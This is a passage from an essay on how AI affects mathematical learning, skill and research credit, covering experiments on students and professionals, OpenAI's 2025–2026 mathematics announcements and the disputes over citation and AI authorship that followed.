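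The closest attempt in university mathematics was at ETH Zurich, where Baumgartner, Daguati and colleagues gave students problems before instruction in an existing course (*Problem‑solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics*, 2025). This required only minor changes to the course and little extra student time. The researchers called the results promising but had no control group, so they did not claim to know what had caused them.

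### Learning with AI at hand

The best-known experiment on AI and learning mathematics took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in a journal in 2025). The pupils, in the ninth to eleventh grades, had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised without AI, some with ordinary ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints without directly revealing the answer.

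According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems but scored about the same on the test as those who had practised without AI.

School pupils learning standard methods are very different from research mathematicians, who choose their own problems and usually want to know why the answer is true. The experiment is more relevant to how a chatbot's effects depend on the way people use it. If ordinary ChatGPT had harmed the pupils simply by being available or distracting them, the version that gave hints should have harmed them too.

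Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 professional programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others (InfoQ, 2026).

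The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Shen and Tamkin think this is how those programmers learned.

They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
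|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

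The people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those who had no AI, and were nearly as fast as those who pasted in code. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able programmers may have asked better questions. The overall difference of 17 points is firmer evidence, because people were randomly assigned to work with or without AI.

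A programmer learning a new library is in some ways like a mathematician entering a neighbouring field, since both already know how to learn such material and have a job to finish. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were told to finish as fast as possible. A mathematician who needs a new theory for a paper usually works with it for months and has many chances to go back over what the AI supplied.

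### A course in writing proofs

The experiment closest to a mathematician's training was in an undergraduate course at Carnegie Mellon on logic, sets, relations and writing proofs. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) offered 153 students two AI tools. One was a chatbot meant to give hints and withhold complete proofs, though students could press it for more. The other commented on a proof only after the student submitted an attempt. A random half of the students received both tools after the first midterm, and the rest received them after the second.

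While only one group had the tools, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework, where full marks were 100 before bonus questions. On the second midterm, which everyone took without AI, that group averaged 70.0 and the other 71.5. After adjusting for scores on the first midterm, the researchers estimated that early access had lowered exam scores by 2.5 points. The plausible range ran from a loss of 5.6 to a gain of 0.7, so there may have been no effect. Students could also use other resources for homework, and the researchers did not track their use of outside AI. If students in the waiting group were using ChatGPT, the experiment compared two groups that both had AI.

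Once everyone had access, students scored about 3 points lower on the third midterm for each extra 100 messages they sent to the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for previous exam scores and confidence. Less confident students sent more messages. This correlation is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, since students who find the course hard may both ask more questions and do worse. Students who used the feedback tool more did not do worse, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the two tools have different effects. Their data do not fully support their recommendation against using a chatbot as a tutor.

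The conversations show what may have gone wrong. One student asked the chatbot to solve a problem about remainders, promising to try to understand the solution. When the chatbot suggested checking a formula that was in fact wrong, the student asked it to do the next step instead and never checked the formula.

Another student had made a real attempt to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The student chose two of the four jacks, then three of the other 12 ranks, then a suit for each of those three cards. This gives 6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480 hands. Choosing any three of the 48 other cards instead gives the correct count, 6 × 17,296 = 103,776. The student's method required those three cards to have different ranks, so it left out hands such as two jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands more than once, which is the opposite mistake.

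The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. The models of late 2026 are much less likely to get a card problem wrong, so bad hints would be less likely to harm students. They can also write every proof in a course like this, which makes it easier for students to skip the work. Of these experiments, this one applies best to doctoral students, because learning to construct proofs is a large part of their training. Even so, a homework problem differs from doctoral research because it takes an evening and someone has chosen it so that a student can solve it.

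### When AI improved exam results

Teachers can do better than just give students a chatbot. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build AI tools for their own courses. About 7,200 students in 55 classes took part over three semesters. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would start a term later. They measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams and compared each class with its own results from earlier years.

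Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analysed students individually and by 0.26 when they compared whole classes. The plausible ranges start just above zero, at 0.06 and 0.02, so the true gain could be small. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who worked on the Turkish experiment, also worked on this one.

The tools included tutors for exam practice, simulated companies that students had to question, and coaches that replied with questions. Most instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could see an answer. The experiment was too small to show which of these features helped. The courses were in applied subjects such as statistics, optimisation and forecasting, and none was in pure mathematics.

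An earlier trial in schools supports the same conclusion. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by a team from Google and the education company Eedi, reported on 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils who had help from an AI model trained for teaching solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. Both organisations had an interest in the product doing well.

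These results count against the idea that AI must weaken learning, but each involved a tool designed to make students think. A research mathematician typically uses a general chatbot designed to solve the problem, and has no instructor insisting on an attempt first. Mathematicians have to supply that discipline themselves, which is probably harder late at night with a deadline.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied people closer to mathematicians in talent and motivation, following 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, does not enforce limits on AI. Yao checked which users had reached two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and keep out those who use it instead of practice.

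This suggests that even very able problem-solvers can produce the same work with AI while differing in what they can do without it, though it is not an experiment and other differences between the users could explain some of the result. Mathematics has competitions like these for school and university students, but professional mathematicians mostly show what they can do through papers, which they write with whatever tools they like.

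### Misjudging what you know

The Turkish pupils who had used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. They did not seem to know how much they were failing to learn, so they may have seen no reason to put the tool away for a while.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave participants logic puzzles before, during and after a period when AI help was available. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI led the researchers to overestimate how they would do alone. A teacher who had seen only the homework in the Carnegie Mellon course would also have overestimated what the students could do without AI.

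The programmers who learned Trio judged their own learning more accurately. Those who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, which matches the quiz results. So adults can notice at least some of the loss, perhaps because they know what mastering something feels like. A first-year doctoral student who has never worked without AI may have less to compare with.

A mathematician who follows every line of a clear AI proof could wrongly conclude that they can use its method on the next problem. A colleague's proof can create the same illusion, but a mathematician who reads ten AI proofs a week has many more chances to make this mistake.

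*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that any harm to people's skills is hard to see in society at large, because companies and researchers can easily record what people produce with AI but rarely measure what the same people can do without it. The paper concludes from controlled experiments that performance with AI often rises while ability without it stays flat or falls, and that the effects depend a lot on how the interaction is designed. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale.

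### Experts and disuse

There is also evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have, which matters for established mathematicians who might accept the findings above but think they concern only students. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Software can now mark suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, examined four Polish centres that introduced such software. The study looked only at procedures that doctors had done without the software.

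Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 such procedures in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The doctors seemed to have become worse at finding adenomas on their own within a few months. But nobody had assigned patients or periods at random, so differences in the patients or the season might explain part of the drop.

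A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with the software, and measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the software and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start.

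Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once people work alone again. Their evidence on the less experienced doctors is limited, because three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

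Spotting growths on a screen is a quick visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, and it has little in common with finding a proof. If the comparison holds, it suggests that a mathematician who relies on AI for most lemmas might be slower without it, and might recover with practice. Being slower would matter less to someone who can always use AI than to someone who has to notice when it is wrong. Granville's concern is that understanding itself comes from doing the detailed work, and detection rates don't measure understanding.

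### Mathematicians who learn more with AI

Some mathematicians say that AI has improved their understanding. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls it "a fantastic tool" for him at this stage of his career. He has used it to prove new theorems, prepare teaching notes and proofread exams, but he most values its help in understanding ideas that interest him. Since he thinks the main point of mathematics is to improve human understanding, he counts this as research going well.

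Najib Idrissi of Université Paris Cité also uses AI a good deal. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026), he says he asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, find counterexamples and try to prove things. With AI, he has finally started on the interesting-looking ideas he had noted down for later over the years. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove a lemma but not the main theorem.

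Understanding still matters to him. If an AI settled a question that had bothered him for years but he could not see why the answer was true, he would not consider the work done. He roughly follows the advice Pavel Etingof of MIT gives young mathematicians, which is to use the tools but keep up with the mathematics, understand what they use and be able to explain it.

This is a good reply to the claim that using AI means giving up thinking. Idrissi and Baker are more like the programmers who asked about concepts than the ones who pasted in code. A mathematician who would once have abandoned an idea because it needed an unfamiliar theory can now start learning that theory, so they may face more hard problems than before. Self-reports are weak evidence of learning, given how badly the Turkish pupils judged their own learning. But an experienced mathematician can check in better ways, such as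 explaining the idea to a sceptical colleague.

The reply works less well for people who are still learning. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find flaws in a promising argument and then reads it critically himself. He checks for extra assumptions that have slipped in and for theorems the AI has applied in settings they do not cover. Finding one such mistake among pages of sensible mathematics takes real expertise, he says, and he acquired his before these tools existed.

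Baker does not claim that what works for him will work for a beginner. He says one thing that makes mathematicians angry is that students use AI to avoid the struggle that prepares them to persist with hard problems, and that he is angry too. His colleague Josephine Yu wrote to him that graduate students "need time and space to struggle", and that she was sad her daughter would probably not have the space that Yu herself had.

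### Struggle and delay

Some of the time mathematicians spend stuck teaches them nothing, such as when a file won't compile or a colleague takes three weeks to send a reference. Neckrasov, the graduate student who lets AI search textbooks for him, does not seem to have lost much, since he still reads the results he needs.

Shen and Tamkin encountered this distinction while designing their experiment. In a trial run, programmers without AI lost time on Python details unrelated to Trio, and only 60% finished. For the main experiment, the researchers gave everyone hints about those details. The programmers without AI still learned more about Trio than those with it, so they still benefited from the relevant difficulties after the irrelevant ones were removed.

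*From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) combined studies that compared students who got guidance during their first attempt at a problem with students who got none, and found no significant difference between them after the lesson that followed. Help does not appear to make the struggle less useful as long as students are still doing the problem. This fits the results from the hint-giving version of ChatGPT in Turkey, and it suggests that supervisors do not help stuck students by refusing to give them any hints.

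A reasonable rule is that difficulty teaches when it is part of the skill you want to learn and you work on it yourself before seeing the answer, though mathematicians will still disagree about particular cases. Heather Macbeth of Imperial College London, who has compared ordinary proofs with versions in Lean, told Quanta Magazine that a lot of research mathematics "is actually computation". She thinks that handing it over frees people to explain the main ideas. Granville would count some of the same work as valuable hands-on practice. Both could be right about themselves, but the answer may be different for students. A student may need to do a calculation ten times before seeing what it is for, even if Macbeth has done it a hundred times and learns nothing new from it.

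The rule is also hard to stick to. Wu and colleagues made AI help cheaper for some participants, who asked for it more often than the others did. A chatbot that charges nothing per question and answers in seconds makes it very tempting to ask for help just when a problem has become hard.

It can also be impossible to tell in advance which effort will be useful. When Gowers was working out differences of cubes, an adult could have told him, correctly, that Euler had already proved the case he was attempting and that his approach would not prove the rest. This would have saved him some hours, but he would have had no particular reason to take the differences of the differences.

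## OpenAI's ten results and the dispute over credit

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results by one of its models. Mathematicians were impressed by the results but objected to how OpenAI had presented them, and within days they complained that the company had failed to credit earlier work. Gowers lost nothing when he learned that Euler had already proved the case of Fermat's Last Theorem he had tried as a boy, but a professional mathematician who rediscovers something can lose a paper, and one whose idea reappears elsewhere without a citation can lose credit for it.

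### What a citation is worth

A mathematician can spend years proving one theorem and get nothing directly for it except a line on a CV, as Bachman notes in *The Leiden Declaration*. The real rewards are reputation, invitations, grants, tenure and promotion, which depend on other people knowing whose theorem it is. They learn this largely from citations, in which mathematicians name the earlier results and ideas they used.

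Priority also affects what other people choose to work on. Bessis (2026) says in *The fall of the theorem economy* that his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He thought of the proof while preparing his last invited talk, after he had left academia to found a machine-learning company. He added the result as an informal remark at the bottom of the final slide, hoping a bright young mathematician would make it part of a broader theory. He now thinks this was a mistake, because claiming the result "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up".

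Authors can credit the right people only if they know where their ideas came from or find out before they publish. Someone who borrows a trick from a paper often remembers reading it, and a careful author searches the literature for anything they have forgotten. A language model can produce the same trick with no indication of where it first appeared. If nobody searches for a source, the idea looks new, and the person who had it first may never learn that they should have been cited.

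### Ten Erdős problems that people had already solved

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then made a much stronger claim, writing that GPT-5 had "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

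The list came from Thomas Bloom's website, and Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on the site means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". GPT-5 had found such papers rather than solving the problems itself. Weil deleted the post.

Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. This seems unfair. By Bloom's account, the model had found references that he had missed, which is useful work, and it was an executive who described them as new solutions. Bloom had started the list for his own use, and some of the problems he moved from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and 2025 had been solved years earlier. Anyone could have avoided the error by asking him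 or opening the papers.

The claim briefly credited a model with ten results that other people had already published. Barreto and Price made a similar mistake two months later, but they were young amateurs who publicly corrected themselves within hours and urged others to search the literature more carefully.

### The announcement of 1 August 2026

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model. They included a disproof of a conjecture about operator algebras, better bounds for error-correcting codes, limits on how efficiently certain circuits can compute, and solutions to three Erdős problems. OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to find all ten results would cost about $2,000 at its prices for an existing model. People wrote up the arguments with the model's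 help, and the model then formalised each one in Lean.

OpenAI's announcement originally said the problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper soon objected. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from the literature without citing them properly. One was about packing spheres in high dimensions and the other about groups, the structures mathematicians use to study symmetry.

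### The earlier idea in the sphere-packing proof

The sphere-packing problem is to find how densely equal balls can fill space. In most dimensions nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians prove upper bounds. Under a bound from 1978, balls in d dimensions can fill at most a fraction of about 2^(−0.5991d) of the space when d is large. Astra improved the bound by raising 0.5991 to 0.6044. In 1,000 dimensions, this makes the bound about 40 times smaller, ignoring lower-order factors.

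Astra's proof starts from a method Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Any reasonable function f has a Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Suppose f and f̂ have the same positive value at the origin, f is zero or negative everywhere at a distance of r or more from the origin, and f̂ is never negative. Then no packing can have a density greater than the volume of a ball of radius r/2.

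The proof is short when the centres of the balls form a regular grid. The grid can be scaled so that neighbouring centres are a distance r apart. Let D be the number of centres per unit of volume. The sum of f over all the centres equals D times the sum of f̂ over a related grid, by a standard formula called Poisson summation. The sum of f is at most f(0), because every other term is zero or negative. The sum of f̂ is at least f̂(0), because no term is negative. So f(0) is at least D times f̂(0). These two values are equal, so D is at most 1, which means there is at most one ball of radius r/2 per unit of volume.

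A smaller r gives a better bound. The difficulty is that any change to f also changes f̂, so it is hard to satisfy the conditions on both at once. A tool called the Mellin transform makes the relationship between them simpler. For a function that depends only on the distance x from the origin, it is

```
M_f(s) = ∫ f(x) · x^(s − 1) dx,   with x running from 0 to infinity
```

In these terms, taking the Fourier transform amounts to reflecting s to d − s and multiplying by a known factor. Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, applied this fact to the functions in the Cohn–Elkies method. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, the paper that contains the proofs, does so too:

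```
2016:  M_f̂(s) = π^(n/2 − s) · Γ(s/2) / Γ((n − s)/2) · M_f(n − s)
2026:  M_ĝ(z) = π^(d/2 − z) · Γ(z/2) / Γ((d − z)/2) · M_g(d − z)
```

Here n and d both stand for the dimension, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The formulas are identical except for the letters used.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, came across the idea in a companion document in which OpenAI explained how the model had reached its results. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) objects that the document presented the use of the Mellin transform as the first new idea, although it had "appeared prominently" in his paper ten years before. OpenAI had not cited that paper. When Miller searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", the paper was the first result,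 though OpenAI's own posting had overtaken it an hour later.

Miller told Scientific American that the problem looked "completely systematic" and pointed to research misconduct. He is right that OpenAI should have cited him, but the formula is not his. Cohn and Miller call it the result of a short calculation and refer to a textbook. OpenAI calls it standard and refers to other reference works, so it does not claim to have discovered the formula. Cohn and Miller's contribution was deciding to use it on these functions.

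They also used it for a different purpose. From numerical evidence they conjectured some surprisingly simple values, for instance that in eight dimensions the Mellin transform of the best function equals exactly 1/15 at s = 4. Astra used the formula to find the limit of the Cohn–Elkies method in high dimensions. Its proof turns any function that satisfies the conditions into a new function g, whose Fourier transform is −g and which is negative only inside a certain ball. The values of g add up to zero overall, so half of its total size must lie in that ball. The Mellin formula then implies that when the dimension d is large, a ball of radius noticeably less than √d/π contains almost none of g. The ball where g is negative must therefore have a radius of at least about √d/π, which limits the method. The proof also modifies the Mellin transform of a bell-shaped curve to build functions that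 come arbitrarily close to this limit.

The estimates and the construction are the hard part, and Miller does not claim credit for them. He writes that he is "deeply impressed" by the result and describes the general offence as plagiarising "less-critical details". OpenAI's introduction also credits him and four colleagues with solving the problem in dimension 24. The omission was real and easy to avoid, but it concerned one early step in a long argument. Whether it amounts to misconduct depends on intent, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI knowingly left out the 2016 paper.

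Miller suggests that either OpenAI was careless about citations or its models have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that they cannot identify their sources. He would like to believe the second explanation, but the October episode makes it harder to believe, since GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom, an expert, did not know about. Finding the origin of a technique is harder than finding a solution to a stated problem, but Miller needed only a few search words.

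### Credit in the paper but not in the announcement

The complaint about the result on groups was different, because OpenAI's paper cited its sources. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set can reproduce any finite part of its multiplication table almost perfectly. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a non-sofic group, until Astra constructed one.

The proof relies on two theorems, which the Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest explained when the result came out. The first, by the institute's Gábor Kun, concerns finite networks that approximate groups with a kind of rigidity called property (T). He proved that after a negligible change, such a network splits into separate pieces, each very well connected. Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology then proved that if a good enough approximation consists of a single such piece, any group that commutes with the rigid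 one must also have good finite approximations.

Astra found a way to match the many pieces given by the first theorem and extract the single piece that the second requires. It then applied the Kun–Thom theorem to a carefully chosen copy of Thompson's group V, a well-known group that does not have the required approximations. This contradiction shows that the larger group containing the copy is not sofic. Thom called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

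The abstract of that chapter in OpenAI's paper names both theorems as the starting point. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, accepted that the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas. He blamed "the big PR machine" for an announcement that made the field seem to be at a standstill, when papers from 2016 and 2019 had supplied the two main ingredients. So Scientific American's statement that neither result had proper citations is too sweeping in the case of this result.

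OpenAI's paper also undermines the announcement in a way the critics did not mention. Its survey of related work lists several recent routes towards a non-sofic group, each of which depended on an unproved assumption. It also says that mathematicians disproved a more general conjecture in 2024 and 2025, with what it calls a "tour-de-force" argument. Nobody had produced a non-sofic group, but few readers of a press announcement would take progress "on the main result" so narrowly that it excluded all this work.

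This matters because many more people, including those who award grants, read announcements than read 250 pages of proofs. OpenAI cited Kun and Thom, but they still needed the Rényi Institute and a magazine to tell the public what they had done.

OpenAI replaced the sentence about a decade without progress with a more accurate one. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper that week. The paper gave no contact address, so Miller had improvised ways to write to OpenAI. On 16 August, almost two weeks after he published his complaint, he added that he had still received no response.

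### What OpenAI owed to earlier authors

In its announcement, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results. Lean can check correctness, but not whether an idea is new or whether earlier work has been cited. A company can therefore automate most of the work of getting a proof right and still need another way to find its sources. For the unit distance problem, the nine mathematicians who wrote the companion paper did much of this by tracing the model's ingredients to earlier number theorists. The ten August results, which OpenAI chose to release together, covered too many fields for any single expert to do the same for all of them.

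The problem came up again in the autumn, after OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. In November 2026 Douglas, Gross and their co-authors reported that they accepted the proof but that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it depends on. After August the company must have known that mathematicians cared about credit. The report is stronger evidence than Miller's complaint because the group had examined the whole proof, while Miller was defending his own paper.

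Mathematicians also fail to cite one another. András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), says that such conduct is more common than the community likes to admit, and that the history of mathematics is full of people scooping each other. He thinks twice before discussing an unfinished project, because someone might take the idea on purpose, or might forget the conversation and later "rediscover" the idea in good faith. He compares the second case to a language model with the conversation in its training data, but says he is not excusing OpenAI.

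The comparison shows that attribution was imperfect before 2026. It also suggests what the standard should be. When a human author misses a source, colleagues point it out and the author adds it in the next version, with some embarrassment. Miller argues that the embarrassment matters to the system, because an academic who announces a stunning result and has plagiarised part of it gets both the recognition and the shame, and "the two come together as a package". A company gets the recognition as publicity for its products, but it is less clear that anyone there feels the shame. Fournier-Facio concluded that OpenAI is now taking part in high-level research, "so they should be held to the same academic standards that we are".

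### The complaint about training data

Miller also makes the more serious charge that OpenAI "surely" used his 2016 paper to train its models, and asks what else could explain the similarity between the passages.

The model could also have reached this step without Miller's paper. The formula is in textbooks, the two papers refer to different textbooks, and someone who needs to control a function and its Fourier transform together might well think of the Mellin transform independently. Miller's paper had been freely available online for ten years, so it was probably in the training data, but that does not show that the model took this step from it. Only OpenAI has records that might help settle the question, and even those might not be enough, because developers generally cannot trace one step of an argument to one document.

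An author who discovers something independently and then learns that it has already been published still has to cite the earlier paper. Miller's complaint about the missing citation is therefore much stronger than his claim about how the omission happened.

Some mathematicians object to companies training models on their papers, even if the models later cite them. They posted the papers for others to read and build on, and expected citations in return. Companies have used the same papers to build commercial products, and Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* describes language models as regurgitating human ideas, often without attribution. One can reply that mathematicians have always learned from each other's papers without asking permission, and that they publish to add to public knowledge. Juhász similarly thinks that mathematics should advance public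 knowledge and understanding, and that anyone can study and generalise an AI proof that people can read. This is a good defence of letting models learn from papers, but it doesn't justify a company leaving out the names of the people who wrote them.

The practical danger is that mathematicians will stop sharing their ideas. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Juhász, some mathematicians were upset because the company had started on the problem after hearing rumours that two researchers, Alpöge and Buckmaster, were making progress. OpenAI denied that private conversations were in its training data, and Juhász does not claim that they were. But Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, warned that incentives may now favour "no longer sharing any promising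 research directions with the broader community" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought this would reverse centuries of open science.

Mathematicians who use AI on unpublished work face the same worry more directly, because they type half-finished ideas into a system run by a company that may be attempting the same problem. According to TNW, whether this is safe currently "depends on believing the lab". Miller could prove that he had the idea first because his published paper has a date on it, but a graduate student whose idea exists only in a chat window would find that much harder.

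### Can an AI be an author?

OpenAI named itself as the only author of the unit distance paper and of the ten results. In the August announcement, it said that attribution should honestly reflect how a result came about. It argued that putting a person's name on a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent what the system had done and what human intellectual work is. The company said that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the formal proofs, while the system produced the mathematical arguments.

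This is a reasonable position on who had the ideas. But an author also has to answer for the paper by replying to questions, correcting mistakes and adding missing references, and a model cannot take on that responsibility. A company can, but as Miller discovered, "OpenAI" is less useful to a reader with a question than the name of a mathematician with an email address. Naming the staff who checked each proof and describing exactly what they did would have been just as honest, and would have given readers someone to write to.

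The computer scientist Lance Fortnow thinks that an AI model is a tool once it has been released, so someone outside OpenAI who uses it to answer an open question, perhaps with a single prompt, need not name its makers as co-authors. On his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), he says this person should still disclose what the model did, as the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics also asks.

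Fortnow then imagines working with a student by email, each putting in equal effort, and then learning that the student had mostly been pasting his messages into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. The student should come off the paper, but Fortnow says it would feel strange to publish it as sole author. An author list suits this kind of work badly, because once the student is removed, no name on it accounts for half the ideas. A note on what the model contributed would solve that, at least for readers who look beyond the names.

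Author lists were never exact records of who did the work. Computational Complexity's *Odd Scenarios about Research Claims and Authorships* (2026) describes two professors who prove a theorem, have their student write it up and leave their own names off to help the student's career. Most people would call this generous, although it misreports who proved the theorem.

Michael Harris, a mathematician who writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, argues that decisions about who counts as an author are ultimately political. He cites Michel Foucault, who thought that in mathematics an author's name had become little more than a way of labelling theorems. Harris seems right that facts about what a model can do won't settle the matter. Mathematicians use author lists to decide whom to hire and whom to ask about a proof, and a model doesn't need to be listed for either purpose. Readers do need to know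 that a model produced the argument, but they can learn that without seeing it listed as an author. MathWorld, an online reference work, describes the non-sofic result as "an AI-generated proof given by OpenAI", and then names the people who have since strengthened it, including Kun, Thom and Fournier-Facio.

### What credit is left for the user

In *Research after AI*, Pai describes a researcher who brings the problem, keeps pushing in one direction, rejects bad answers, recognises a good construction and writes up the argument responsibly, but gets the key move from the AI. "What exactly did I do?" he asks. He thinks it is too easy to answer that he merely used a tool.

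Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service support and is one of the most active contributors to Bloom's website, told Quanta Magazine that "a lot of my recent papers should be mostly credited to AI" because he did not come up with the ideas. He claims credit for working out what a model's proof means, simplifying it and generalising it, and he says the proofs he finally writes are easier for other people to read. Price feeds each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot for checking and repeats this until he has something plausible, but he says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the result. He relies on Barreto to help find experts who can. In May 2026 both of them were co-authors, with Tao and others, of a paper that settled a significant Erdős problem, but the list of names does not show who did what.

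In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University of China suggests that anyone judging a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author did that part by hand. The author would then get credit for what is left, which might be choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept, organising a theory or taking responsibility for the mathematics.

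Authors would still disclose what they used AI for, such as searching the literature or repairing a proof. But Guo thinks nobody can reliably detect hidden use from a paper's style, so evaluators should apply the same subtraction to everyone. This is the proposal's best feature, because authors gain nothing by hiding AI use that evaluators already assume.

The rule is harsh on mathematicians who work without AI. A doctoral student who spends six months proving a lemma would get no credit if a chatbot could prove it in an hour, even if the student learned a great deal. Guo proposes the rule for judging papers, and students could be judged differently, but hiring committees mostly see papers.

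It is also hard to say what a standard tool can reproduce. The answer changes with every new model, so a proof that earned credit when it was written might earn none within a year. Once a paper is public, a model may have trained on it or be able to look it up, so getting the key idea from the model tells an evaluator little about how hard the idea was to find. A fair test would use the tools that existed when the author did the work, without access to the paper, and few committees are likely to go to that trouble. Guo's list of what deserves credit is easier to accept than subtracting what a tool can reproduce, since mathematicians already admire people who ask good questions and invent useful concepts.

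Juhász does not see why a purely human solution should be better for the public than one found with AI, and he thinks that excluding AI to preserve a familiar kind of work is a form of Luddism. He says people can still value a human proof as a human achievement, the way they value handcrafted goods. On this view, a mathematician who works without AI deserves admiration for it but has no right to keep a problem unsolved in the meantime. This argument is persuasive as far as the public is concerned, but it is less comforting to someone who needs a job, because few people make a living from handcrafted goods once factories produce the same thing.

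Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, would rather change what mathematicians earn credit for. They expect AI to push the profession away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They propose that departments hire more on the basis of talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Candidates could show in conversation that they understand a proof, whoever found it, so committees would have much less need to work out what share of a paper is the candidate's own work. This would take far more of a committee's time than counting papers, and it might favour confident speakers. It also would not help Miller, who wants a citation for an idea he published ten years ago.

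Van Doorn had expected some of this, and in 2024 he took six months off from his job to do mathematics while he still thought he was better at it than AI. He told Quanta Magazine that he wanted to finish his projects while they could still be his own work.

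## Two declarations and the mathematicians who did not sign

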